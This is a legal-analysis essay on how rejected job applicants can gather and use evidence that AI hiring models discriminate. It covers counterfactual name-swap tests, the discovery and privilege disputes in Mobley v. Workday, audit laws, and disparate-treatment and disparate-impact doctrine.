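The gap nearly disappeared. It had been as large as 11 points in four open models, and the edit usually brought it below 1 point and always below 2.5. The researchers had found the direction using simple invented scenarios, yet the edit also shrank the gap between applicants with ties to historically Black colleges and those with ties to mostly white ones. A college can signal prestige as well as race, and a matched test alone couldn't have shown which mattered, but the edit is good evidence that race did.

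Erasing race and sex from a model gives imperfect evidence of whether they influenced its decisions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that erasing a property tests its influence only if the procedure removes nothing else. The edit lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, so it evidently removed a little more than race and sex. An employer's expert could argue that it also removed information the employer may legitimately consider.

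An expert could make the same edit to one rejected applicant's file and rerun it, a test with no equivalent for a recruiter. If the model reliably rejects the original and accepts the edited version, the applicant has something close to a reason for her own rejection.

Inspection can also reveal differences that have not affected any decision. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how models represent a person's expertise. It found differences between demographic groups even where tests of the models' behaviour found none, and altering those representations changed hiring rates. An applicant can't sue over a difference that changed nothing, but an auditor should still treat it as a warning, because a new instruction or a stricter cut-off might cause it to affect decisions.

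Even a model that uses race may use it to help the group one would expect it to harm. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college whose Black applicants get weaker recommendation letters than they deserve because their teachers are biased. An algorithm given each applicant's race can learn that Black students earn better grades than their letters suggest, and correct for it. An expert who reports only that this model "uses race" leaves out whether it helps or harms Black applicants. Whether the law allows the correction is a separate question.

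### Which legal questions need a reason

An applicant who claims that she would have got the interview if she were a man needs to show only a pattern in the model's decisions, and repeatedly swapping male and female names on the same application can reveal one. A pattern is also enough for the first step of a disparate-impact case, which is to show that a practice causes the disparity.

A plaintiff who argues that sex was one motivating factor among several may need evidence beyond the final decision. Suppose the cut-off is 70, and the model gives her application 52 under her own name and 64 under a man's. It rejects both versions, so the 12-point penalty appears only in the scores. If the system produces only a yes or a no and rejects both versions every time, evidence from inside the model may be the only kind available.

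To justify the practice in a disparate-impact case, the employer has to explain what the score predicts and why that outcome matters for the job. Accurate predictions of managers' ratings would be a poor defence if the ratings were biased.

Claims about intent also require a reason, and the evidence for it has to come from people rather than the model. If a firm penalised career breaks in order to keep out mothers, that is disparate treatment, even if changing the name on an application never changes the result. The proof would come from the emails and testimony of whoever chose the rule. Punitive damages under Title VII also depend on a person's state of mind, because they require malice or reckless indifference to the applicant's rights. The applicant may still be better off if a model rejected her, since only a few people chose it and set it up, while any of the twenty recruiters could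 have had a private reason for turning her down.

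## Who can get the model, the records and the test results

A rejected applicant usually starts with only her own application and a rejection email. The employer has her file and the settings of its screening software, a vendor often has the model, and either may already have tested the model for bias. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit filed in federal court in San Francisco in February 2023, is the best-documented attempt to get such evidence.

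### The Workday case

Workday sells recruiting software to other companies. Employers received more than 356 million applications through it in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, according to testimony reported by Columbus' BIN 1230 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using the software and was rejected every time. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he got some rejections outside business hours and within an hour of applying. He and the other plaintiffs say the software puts Black, female, older and disabled applicants at a disadvantage. Workday denies this and says its customers decide whom to reject.

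Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new vacancy. Workday says that two companies built these features using different data, and that each employer chooses which to switch on and how to configure them. If so, the plaintiffs are dealing with many deployed systems rather than a single model.

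Applicants first had to find out whether the software had scored them. The plaintiffs wanted applicants to see a list of Workday's customers and identify the employers they had applied to, but Workday objected that revealing the list would hurt its business. HR Dive reported that in August 2025 Judge Rita Lin told Workday to give an outside administrator a list of the employers that had enabled its AI features, so the administrator could check who was eligible to join the case.

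More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday now argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of them. It adds that applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison proves little, because with about one offer for every thirteen applications, most people will report rejection or silence whoever reads their résumé. But establishing whether the AI features scored a particular applicant is a real problem. It has no close equivalent in a firm with twenty recruiters, where nobody disputes that recruiters did the screening.

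### Seven months without a subpoena

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other and, through a formal demand called a subpoena, from third parties. The lawyers have to request the evidence for discovery to work. In January 2026, a week before a major filing was due, Mobley's lawyers asked for six more months because Workday had been slow to hand over documents.

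Workday replied with evidence that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been, in Judge Lin's words, "asleep at the wheel for the past seven months" (*Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The lawyers had received a customer list in October 2025 but had sent no subpoenas. They seemed not to have downloaded some of Workday's documents for months, and they had never filed a brief on bias tests and customer data that another judge had requested. Lin cancelled the deadline and acknowledged that Workday was still producing documents, but she questioned whether the lawyers could adequately represent so many people.

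A case like this needs a legal team that can pursue hundreds of employers and pay technical experts, and few rejected applicants could find one on their own. So part of the delay was unrelated to AI or trade secrets.

### The company's own bias tests

Workday had tested its software for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the data, the testing code and the results. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request because attorney-client privilege protected them. This privilege keeps confidential what clients and lawyers tell each other to get or give legal advice, but it does not normally protect the underlying facts. For example, a driver who has discussed a crash with her lawyer can keep that conversation private but must still say how fast she was driving.

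The plaintiffs argued that test data are facts and that code is the work of engineers. According to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that advises defendants, the plaintiffs lost because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests, the tests were meant to obtain legal advice, and the company had not submitted the results to a regulator. Beeler relied on a 2004 case which held that raw data are not privileged, but that a lawyer's choice of what to compile and how to analyse it can be, because it may reveal the lawyer's thinking.

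The plaintiffs also said that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough to give up the privilege. Judge Lin upheld the decision on 24 June.

The ruling covers Workday's tests of the software but not the software itself, so Houston Harbaugh's description of the plaintiffs as seeking "the guts of its AI program" overstates what they lost. A plaintiff who can't get the company's test results may still be able to run a new test.

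*Upjohn Co. v. United States*, the 1981 Supreme Court case the plaintiffs relied on, illustrates the difference. Upjohn's lawyers had sent managers a questionnaire about payments to foreign officials. The Court let the company withhold the answers but pointed out that the government was free to question the managers itself. The equivalent for a model is running the software. If the plaintiffs' expert can do that, losing Workday's results mostly means paying for new tests, though the results might also have shown what Workday knew and when, which no new test can establish. If the expert can't run the software, the privilege harms the plaintiffs' case far more.

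The same privilege protects a lawyer's internal review of twenty recruiters, but the recruiters would still have to testify.

#### What companies will do next

Houston Harbaugh calls the ruling a roadmap and advises lawyers to choose the test data from the start, document that the tests are for legal advice, and keep them separate from any tests that regulators require. It also warns that a company that cites favourable results in its defence in court may have to disclose the data behind them.

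A company can publish its test results if they are good and keep them confidential through its lawyers if they are bad. Outsiders should therefore expect voluntary disclosures to make the software look fairer than it is.

The protection has limits. Favro, in *AI Governance*, contrasts the Workday ruling with a copyright case against OpenAI, in which a court refused to protect a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs because it was a business document and the lawyers had little to do with making it. A company that tests its hiring software as routine quality control would probably be denied protection too. The magistrate's Workday ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

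Similar protection can help plaintiffs. In 2024 a federal judge in California held that authors suing OpenAI did not have to reveal all the prompts their lawyers had tried on ChatGPT before filing the case. A rejected applicant's lawyers might likewise test a model in private, though an expert who testifies has to disclose the data behind their opinion.

Even if the plaintiffs had won, the records might have been incomplete. They complained that Workday had not kept its audit data from 2023 and 2024. In an earlier order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Beeler accepted Workday's statement that it had no data on applicants' group membership for the bias evaluations the plaintiffs had asked about.

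### Whose applicant records are they?

The plaintiffs also wanted the records of people who had applied for jobs with Workday's customers. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must produce relevant material in its "possession, custody, or control". A party controls material if it has a legal right to get it on demand. Patients usually control the medical records at their doctor's office, because they are entitled to a copy. A storage company doesn't control the papers in a customer's locked unit, because it has no right to take them.

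Beeler held that Workday was more like the storage company. Under its standard contract, Workday must keep customers' data confidential unless the law requires disclosure, and customers can go to court to block that disclosure. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) adds that the contract gives each customer ownership of its own content, and concludes that the ruling depended almost entirely on such wording. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had control because the contract allowed it to hand over data under a court order. Beeler disagreed because a right that depends on a court order is not a right to get the data on demand.

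The outcome is somewhat circular, because Workday could release the data only if a court ordered it to, and the court would not order it because Workday had no right to the data without an order. Rule 34 also covers possession, which is arguably a separate question from legal right when a company's systems store the applications. In June, Judge Lin told Workday to respond on that point.

The ruling left the plaintiffs to seek the data from the employers. But Maatman and colleagues report that some subpoenaed companies had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. Beeler encouraged everyone involved to reach an agreement. If an employer still refuses, the dispute normally starts in a court near that employer, so a case involving 112 employers could lead to disputes in courts across the country.

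#### What the plaintiffs obtained

The court did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, including the EEO-1 forms on which large US employers count staff by job category, race and sex. Beeler considered these relevant because Workday hires with the same AI tools, so the reports could help show what it knew about disparities. They are weak evidence about the software itself, because an EEO-1 form counts the people a company employs, not those it turned away, and does not give their ages.

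The plaintiffs had obtained some applicant data by November 2026. Workday said in a filing that month that these data also lacked ages, that the plaintiffs' expert had therefore not analysed age, and that the expert had declined to give an opinion on causation. This is only Workday's account, and the court will not hear the motions until 9 March 2027. *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (2025) noted that nobody had established whether Workday's algorithms produced measurable disparities between groups. A year later, the parties are still arguing largely about whether the data could be used to find out.

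An expert with access to the software could run a matched test without the missing ages. The expert would take a real résumé, move the graduation and employment dates back by twenty years, and compare the scores of the two versions. A plaintiff with poor records therefore has more reason to ask for the model.

#### The same request to an employer with recruiters

An applicant suing a firm can get records more easily if twenty recruiters screened the applications than if software did. The firm employs the recruiters and controls its applications, interview notes, emails and personnel files, so she can ask one defendant for all of them. When software does the screening, the employer may have the records, a vendor the scoring system, and a third company the language model behind it.

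Much of the trouble in Mobley's case comes from suing the vendor over hundreds of employers at once. Someone who sues a single employer can demand its applicant records directly, and the employer can't use Beeler's reasoning if it owns the records under its contract. That plaintiff would have far fewer decisions to analyse, but this matters much less for a matched test than for a record audit.

### Could an expert run the model?

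Rule 34 lets a party ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic material, which seems broad enough to include submitting applications to a screening system. Beeler's ruling on the bias tests does not decide whether it does.

A vendor would probably object that its model is a trade secret. US courts don't protect trade secrets absolutely, and a judge can allow access under a protective order that limits who sees the material and how they may use it. The federal court hearing Mobley's case publishes a standard order for disputes over sensitive technology, under which an expert can read source code on a secured computer in a room without internet access. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI agreed to similar conditions for inspecting its training data.

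Courts have both granted and refused access to secret software in other fields:

- In 2008 a judge refused to let Viacom see the source code of YouTube's search function. Viacom suspected that the code helped people find pirated videos but had little evidence for it. The judge did order Google, YouTube's owner, to hand over records of what users had watched.
- In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a murder defendant's experts could examine the source code of the DNA-analysis program TrueAllele under a protective order. The court put the defendant's right to challenge the evidence ahead of the maker's wish for secrecy.
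- Teachers in Houston sued over performance scores that the software company SAS had calculated from pupils' test results. Their expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores. In 2017 a judge let the teachers take their claim of unfair procedure to trial, and the school district later settled.

A plaintiff in a hiring case has less at stake than a murder defendant, and a court may want some evidence of discrimination before it orders a vendor to cooperate. The Houston case also shows the risk of fighting too hard for source code. A tester needs a working system for counterfactual probing but does not have to see inside it.

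That should make the request easier to grant. The expert could send the vendor a file of applications, and the vendor could run them on its own servers with the employer's settings and return the scores without handing over the model. A test of 1,000 pairs takes only 2,000 queries, which should ease a vendor's worry that someone could use the scores to build a copy. Workday's recruiting software received about 2,000 applications every three minutes in 2024.

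The harder problem is trusting the results, because the vendor would run the test itself and would know it was a test. A neutral expert could supervise and mix the altered applications with ordinary ones. Whoever runs the test also has to show that the tested system is the one the employer used.

If an employer screens applicants with a commercial language model such as GPT-6.1 Sol, the expert may not need the provider's help, because anyone can rent the same model. The expert would need the employer's instructions, settings and job applications, which the employer would normally control, and would have to get them before the provider withdrew that version of the model.

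#### Depositions

The nearest equivalent for a recruiter is a deposition, in which a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial. Federal rules normally allow each side ten depositions of up to seven hours. A plaintiff would need the other side's agreement or the judge's permission to question all twenty recruiters, and no judge would make the recruiters assess 2,000 applications.

But a plaintiff can count on getting depositions, while she would probably have to fight for a supervised test of a model and might lose. If she loses, she can still question the people who chose and configured the system, but they may not know why it rejected her.

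### Applying through the front door

An outsider can also test a hiring system without asking anyone for access, by applying for a job. In 2020 a woman over 55 applied to iTutorGroup, which hired tutors to teach English online, and received an immediate rejection. She applied again the next day, changing only her date of birth to a later one, and the company offered her an interview. The EEOC sued, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000.

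Two applications worked so well because the alleged rule was absolute. With an ordinary model, one pair could easily be luck. Suppose a model accepts an application with probability $p$ whichever name is on it, and treats each submission independently. The chance that a given pair succeeds only under the man's name is

$$p(1-p)\leq\frac{1}{4}$$

The probability that three pairs out of three come out that way is at most $(1/4)^3$, or 1 in 64, so a few applications can reveal a strong effect. To detect a gap of two percentage points, a tester would need about 1,000 pairs, and somebody would notice that many applications on any employer's website.

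Portal tests have other weaknesses. The tester usually sees only the final result, perhaps weeks later, and can't tell whether the software or a recruiter made the decision. The system may also link two applications through a phone number or an earlier account. But the tester knows that the applications went through the employer's live hiring process, which no laboratory audit can guarantee.

Researchers use the same method to test human recruiters, so outsiders gain no new right of access when an employer uses a model. The evidence is better when software screens everyone, because the same model handles every application.

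#### Whether such tests are legal

Academics who planned to test job websites for discrimination with fake job seekers and fake vacancies feared their research would be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, because many websites' terms of service prohibit false information. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington held that breaking a site's terms in this way would not violate the Act. A year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court also read the law narrowly, as covering people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them but not people who misuse access they already have.

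A tester who avoids prosecution can still face a lawsuit for breach of contract. In 2022 a California judge found that hiQ, a data company, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because people working for it had created false profiles. A company could also close the tester's accounts. Outside testing is therefore safest when the applicant uses her own true details, but then she can't vary the trait being tested. A law protecting good-faith discrimination tests from such contract terms would make it easier to test both models and human recruiters, since recruiters also receive applications through websites.

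### Regulators and published audits

Once someone files a charge, the EEOC can demand relevant evidence from the employer without waiting for a lawsuit, and can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Title VII, written in 1964, gives it the right to examine and copy evidence but does not mention running software. The agency has also withdrawn from disparate-impact cases, so it is less likely to use these powers on a system that never receives an applicant's race or sex.

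Under the EU's AI Act, a public body that enforces laws protecting fundamental rights can ask the market regulator to organise a technical test of a system if the documentation doesn't show whether the system has broken those laws. No comparable provision lets an equality body demand that a firm's recruiters take a test.

Required public audits avoid the privilege that protected Workday's tests, but they have not fully solved the problem of access. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state comptroller found in December 2025 that enforcement had been ineffective. The city had misdirected complaints and reviewed published audits only superficially.

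Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found published audits from 18. The others may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that largely replace human judgment and lets employers decide whether theirs do. The fine is $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day counts separately, so a year of unlawful use would cost at most about $546,500, which is modest for a large company.

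The published summaries also give selection rates and impact ratios, which can hide large differences between jobs. No one can use them to submit an application or examine a particular rejection. Even so, the city has no equivalent audit for recruiters.

Connecticut will help applicants at an earlier stage. Mills writes that from October 2027, employers there will have to disclose a hiring tool's purpose, its trade name and the categories of data it uses. An applicant would at least know from the trade name which company to ask.

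### The Eightfold suit and the right to see a report

Two job applicants are trying to get access through a much older law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, they allege that the hiring-software company Eightfold compiled profiles of applicants and scored them without proper disclosure. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, describes the suit as a test of whether the Act covers such scores.

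Congress passed the Act in 1970 for credit bureaus, but it also covers reports that outside companies compile to help employers judge applicants. An employer must get an applicant's written permission before obtaining such a report, and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She can also see what the reporting company has on file and dispute mistakes. The plaintiffs argue that an Eightfold profile is such a report. Eightfold could reply that it only processes data on the employer's behalf, much as a spreadsheet would.

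Even a victory might not let an applicant see her whole file. The Act does not require reporting companies to include "risk scores or predictors" when a person asks to see her file, and a job-fit score sounds like a predictor. The duty to give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her is more promising because it has no such exception. If the report the employer received included the score, she would have a good argument for receiving it too.

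With a copy of her report, the applicant could prove that the software had scored her, which Workday says most of the people in its case cannot do. The report could also reveal a missing qualification or a wrong date, and she could compare the original score with any later rerun. But it would not let her change her name to a man's and run the model again. She would have no similar right to the assessments made by the firm's twenty recruiters, because the Act does not cover an employer's own assessment of an applicant.

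## What a court can do with the evidence

Suppose the applicant's expert gets access to the employer's model and shows that it scores her application lower under a woman's name than under a man's. To win, the applicant has to fit that finding into rules that courts developed for human managers, and some of those rules suit a model much better than others.

### One policy or many

Few people can afford to sue over a single rejection, so it matters a great deal whether applicants can sue together. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2011, three women tried to represent about 1.5 million current and former female employees. Wal-Mart left most decisions on pay and promotion to local managers across some 3,400 stores, and the women argued that the managers used this freedom to favour men. They offered statistics, about 120 individual accounts, and testimony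 from the sociologist William Bielby that the company's culture left it vulnerable to bias.

The women lost by five votes to four. A class action needs a common question whose answer settles something central to everyone's claim, and Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that nothing connected the reasons for millions of separate decisions. The only company-wide policy the women had proved was letting local managers decide, which he called "a policy against having uniform employment practices". Bielby could not say whether stereotypes determined 0.5 per cent or 95 per cent of the decisions.

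An employer can therefore make a joint lawsuit harder by giving its staff more discretion. But Scalia repeated an exception from an earlier case, under which applicants could clearly sue together if the employer had used "a biased testing procedure" on all of them. A model that scores every applicant looks very much like a testing procedure, which Wal-Mart did not have.

Judge Lin quoted that exception in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025). She let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and had not recommended them. She treated the recommendation system as one "unified policy", so its effect on older applicants was a single question for the whole group.

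Workday replied that customers choose whether to switch its AI features on, and that the effect of one tool would depend on whom each customer already employed. Lin answered that the group included only people whose applications the AI had processed. She added that a large company's policy often affects some regions more than others, as in a sex discrimination case against Costco. Workday can still try to prove that its AI does not work in a unified way.

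The plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations to win certification at this first stage, and its only consequence is a notice telling people that they may join. Once the parties have exchanged evidence, Workday can ask the judge to break up the group, and she will then look at the evidence much more closely. *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) still described the certification as provisional in July 2026. Mobley's separate request for an ordinary class action, which must meet the stricter standard from *Dukes*, was undecided when Law360 published *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* in February 2026.

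Treating a hiring system as one policy can also deprive plaintiffs of their best evidence. Mobley alleges in his complaint that Workday's tools draw on pymetrics, whose software passed Bommasani and colleagues' test only when they pooled results across jobs. Plaintiffs who call such a system a single policy could win the right to sue together and then lose on the pooled figures. Suing position by position would give them stronger figures but far fewer people in each case.

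### Who answers for the model

Mobley could sue the vendor and none of the employers because Title VII counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Lin held that Workday would be an agent if, as he alleged, employers had given it the job of recommending some applicants and rejecting others. She said a spreadsheet's maker would not be liable if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and reject everyone over 40, because the maker has no part in choosing whom to hire.

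An agent normally works under the control of whoever hired it. Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the right to control an agent is enough, even if the employer never uses it. Employers can't see how Workday's software reaches its scores, but they can end the contract, turn features off or overrule a result. If Chang is right, Workday's argument that customers control its features could hurt its case, because it helps to show that Workday is their agent. Workday does better to argue that its software only applies criteria the customers chose, as a spreadsheet does, but the evidence may not support that.

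California law offers a more direct route. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that in June 2026 Lin rejected the argument that Workday's liability must depend on its customers' liability. Under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, a company that carries out regulated hiring work for an employer is responsible for its own conduct. Lin also let applicants who live outside California bring claims under the state's law, because they allege that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its headquarters there.

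### Whose motive counts

Title VII prohibits an employer from rejecting someone "because of" her sex, and a matched test seems to show directly whether that happened. But courts also describe disparate treatment as intentional discrimination, and it is not obvious who, if anyone, intended to discriminate when a language model lowers an applicant's score.

In the 2024 order, Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. She accepted that Workday's tools could plausibly have inferred that he was Black and over 40, because his applications listed a degree from a historically Black college and a graduation date of 1995. But he had alleged only that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, and the federal appeals court for the western states has held that knowing about a policy's effects is not the same as intending them. She said he could ask to revive the claims if discovery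 produced evidence of intent.

That ruling concerned software that allegedly had unequal effects, and it leaves open the case of a model that gives a different answer when only the name changes. Two older Supreme Court decisions suggest that a plaintiff in such a case needn't prove hostility. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred women who could have children from jobs that involved lead. Both employers had reasons other than dislike of women, but both lost because their rules treated people differently by sex.

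An employer would answer that its managers had written sex into neither the model nor its instructions. The managers in the two older cases, by contrast, knew exactly what their rules were. The plaintiff could reply that the employer adopted the model as its rule for choosing people, and that the test shows what the rule does. It would be a stretch for her also to quote Lin's statement that the law does not distinguish between an automated agent and "a live human one", because Lin was deciding whether a software company could be an agent, and in the same order she looked for intent in Workday, not in its software.

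An employer that has never tested its model can plausibly say that it did not know the name mattered. But if it sees reliable evidence that women lose points for being women and keeps using the model, it is knowingly applying a sex-based rule, much as the pension fund did in *Manhart*. I think a court should treat that as disparate treatment, but this is an argument from older cases and not settled law. The risk of such a ruling also gives cautious employers a reason not to test.

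The law applies more easily to the twenty recruiters. If one of them turned the applicant down because she is a woman, that recruiter's motive is enough to make the employer liable. Her difficulty is identifying the recruiter and proving the motive.

Many recent language models show gaps that disfavor white men, so white men may well be among the first plaintiffs to use a matched test. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs from majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard than other plaintiffs.

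### Disparate impact, step by step

A plaintiff can win a disparate-impact claim without proving motive. The plaintiff must first prove that a practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show a business justification for the practice. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by proving that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative.

At the start of a case the first step is not demanding. Lin let Mobley's claim go ahead largely because of his unbroken run of rejections, one of which arrived at 1:50 in the morning. If each application had independently had the average chance of an offer on Workday's platform, about one in thirteen, only about one person in 3,000 would be rejected 100 times in a row:

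$$\left(\frac{12}{13}\right)^{100}\approx 0.0003$$

But his applications were not independent, because any weakness in his record would have counted against him every time. His run of rejections may justify an investigation, but he will need much better evidence at trial.

#### Looking for a better model

A model helps a plaintiff most at the third step. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to a firm, and its model picks 120 men and 80 women for interview. An expert retrains the model without information about career breaks, and the new version picks 106 men and 94 women from the same applicants. The gap in selection rates falls from 8 percentage points to 2.4. If the two versions predict sales equally well, the firm will struggle to explain why it needs the first one.

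Less discriminatory alternatives to a model are often available because many models can predict an outcome about equally well while selecting different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. A plaintiff challenging the decisions of twenty recruiters could suggest structured interviews or better training, but nobody could know how much either would narrow the gap between groups without trying it on real applicants.

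An expert who tries a thousand alternatives on one set of applicants will find some that look fairer by luck, so the chosen version has to be tested again on different applicants. It is also hard to prove that two models are equally good at judging people the firm never hired. A rented language model may have no measure of performance at all. The plaintiff would then do better to propose a simple change, such as removing names from applications before the model processes them, since an employer can hardly claim that it needs names to judge ability.

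Title VII also limits how an employer can fix a disparity. It forbids adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Court also said that an employer may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. Replacing a model before it scores anyone is therefore much safer than changing the results afterwards.

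#### The federal government's narrower reading

An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The EEOC had already removed its guidance on AI hiring tools from its website that January, as Chang recounts. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department memo dated 9 June, rejects the EEOC's reading of the law but keeps a much weaker version of the disparate-impact rule. Bloomberg Government overstated the memo's scope when it reported that the memo had declared disparate-impact liability under Title VII unconstitutional.

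On their reading, a disparity matters only as a way of exposing employers who probably discriminated on purpose. They make all three steps harder for plaintiffs:

- The plaintiff must show, from her first court filing onwards, that the practice itself caused the disparity.
- The employer needs only a rational connection between the practice and a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that one exists.
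- The plaintiff must produce specific evidence of an alternative that works just as well, including on cost.

The lawyers say courts should presume that certain practices are job-related, including high school graduation requirements, the kind of requirement the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*.

The memo binds federal agencies, not judges, but it may indicate how the law will change. The lawyers rely on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting-rights case in which the Supreme Court limited a similar rule to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Court could limit Title VII in the same way.

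If it did, a plaintiff would have a stronger case against a model than against a pool of recruiters. Almost any model would pass the second step, so her case would depend on showing causation at the first and an equally good alternative at the third. An expert with a working copy of the model can produce evidence of both by running two versions on the same applicants. Such good evidence hardly ever exists for twenty recruiters.

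The memo also creates a problem for employers who want to comply. Under the memo, even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. But the third step penalises an employer for refusing an alternative whose only advantage is a smaller disparity. An employer that replaces its model should therefore keep a record of how well each version predicts performance, so that it can show a reason for the change other than racial balance.

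#### Age claims by job applicants

The claim that has gone furthest against Workday is for age discrimination, under a different statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Workday argued that the Act lets employees bring disparate-impact claims but not job applicants. Two federal appeals courts, covering Illinois, Indiana, Wisconsin, Florida, Georgia and Alabama, have taken that view. Lin disagreed in March 2026, relying partly on the EEOC's longstanding interpretation of the Act, according to HR Dive (2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal before the case ends. For now, an older applicant's right to bring this claim therefore depends on where they sue.

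An age claim also gives her fewer ways to win. The employer can defend itself by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that this defence does not require it to consider less harmful alternatives. So the plaintiffs suing Workday would not win the age case just by finding an equally accurate model that was much fairer to people over 40.

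In the same lawsuit, one plaintiff, who has had cancer, alleges that the software can detect proxies for illness, such as medical leave or gaps in employment. Lin dismissed the plaintiff's disability claim in March because it did not explain how the software discriminated, but let a more detailed version proceed in June.

### Getting the test into evidence

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a jury can hear an expert's testimony only if the judge finds it more likely than not that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that were reliably applied.

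Counterfactual probing should be able to meet them. The other side's expert can repeat the test, calculate its error rate and try different names. Probing also supplies the kind of figure that Bielby could not give, such as the share of applications on which the model's answer changed with the name. The employer's lawyers would concentrate on whether the expert tested the same version of the model with the same instructions, since a test that changed either may be weak evidence about the decision in dispute.

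Federal judges have also considered a special rule for AI evidence. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI but may not cover AI output that a party presents without an expert. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to that output. After mixed public comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the proposal. It planned further study and prepared a new draft that would ordinarily require a party to present AI output through an expert. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

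The delay should make little difference to the applicant. Her expert would testify about the model, so Rule 702 would already apply. She would also be offering the model's test answers as examples of the conduct she is complaining about, like a bundle of rejection letters from a recruiter, rather than as opinions for the court to believe. Rule 707 would matter more if the employer offered the model's low score as proof that she was a weak candidate without calling anyone who could explain it.

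The two best-known American cases over hiring software don't show how a judge would treat such a test. iTutorGroup settled, and the court in Mobley's case has not yet ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that these tools had led to little litigation of any kind by June 2026. Experts say this is partly because applicants don't know when an employer uses AI.

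### Who is allowed to sue

To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which requires a real injury. This is a problem for testers, who never wanted the job or the flat. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), an estate agent had told a Black tester that no flats were available and told a white tester that some were. The Supreme Court let the Black tester sue although she never intended to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available homes. The white tester could not sue on that ground because the agent had told him the truth.

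Title VII contains no similar right to information, and courts have disagreed about whether employment testers can sue. In 1994 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected claims by Black testers whom an employment agency had allegedly refused to refer for jobs. In 2000 a federal appeals court in Chicago let two testers sue under Title VII. The Supreme Court has since become stricter about what counts as an injury. In 2023 it dismissed a case about whether a disability-rights tester could sue hotels she never meant to visit, without deciding the question.

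With a model, the plaintiff and the tester can be different people. A rejected applicant can sue, and her expert can later produce evidence by running altered versions of her application through the model, so nobody has to pose as a job seeker.

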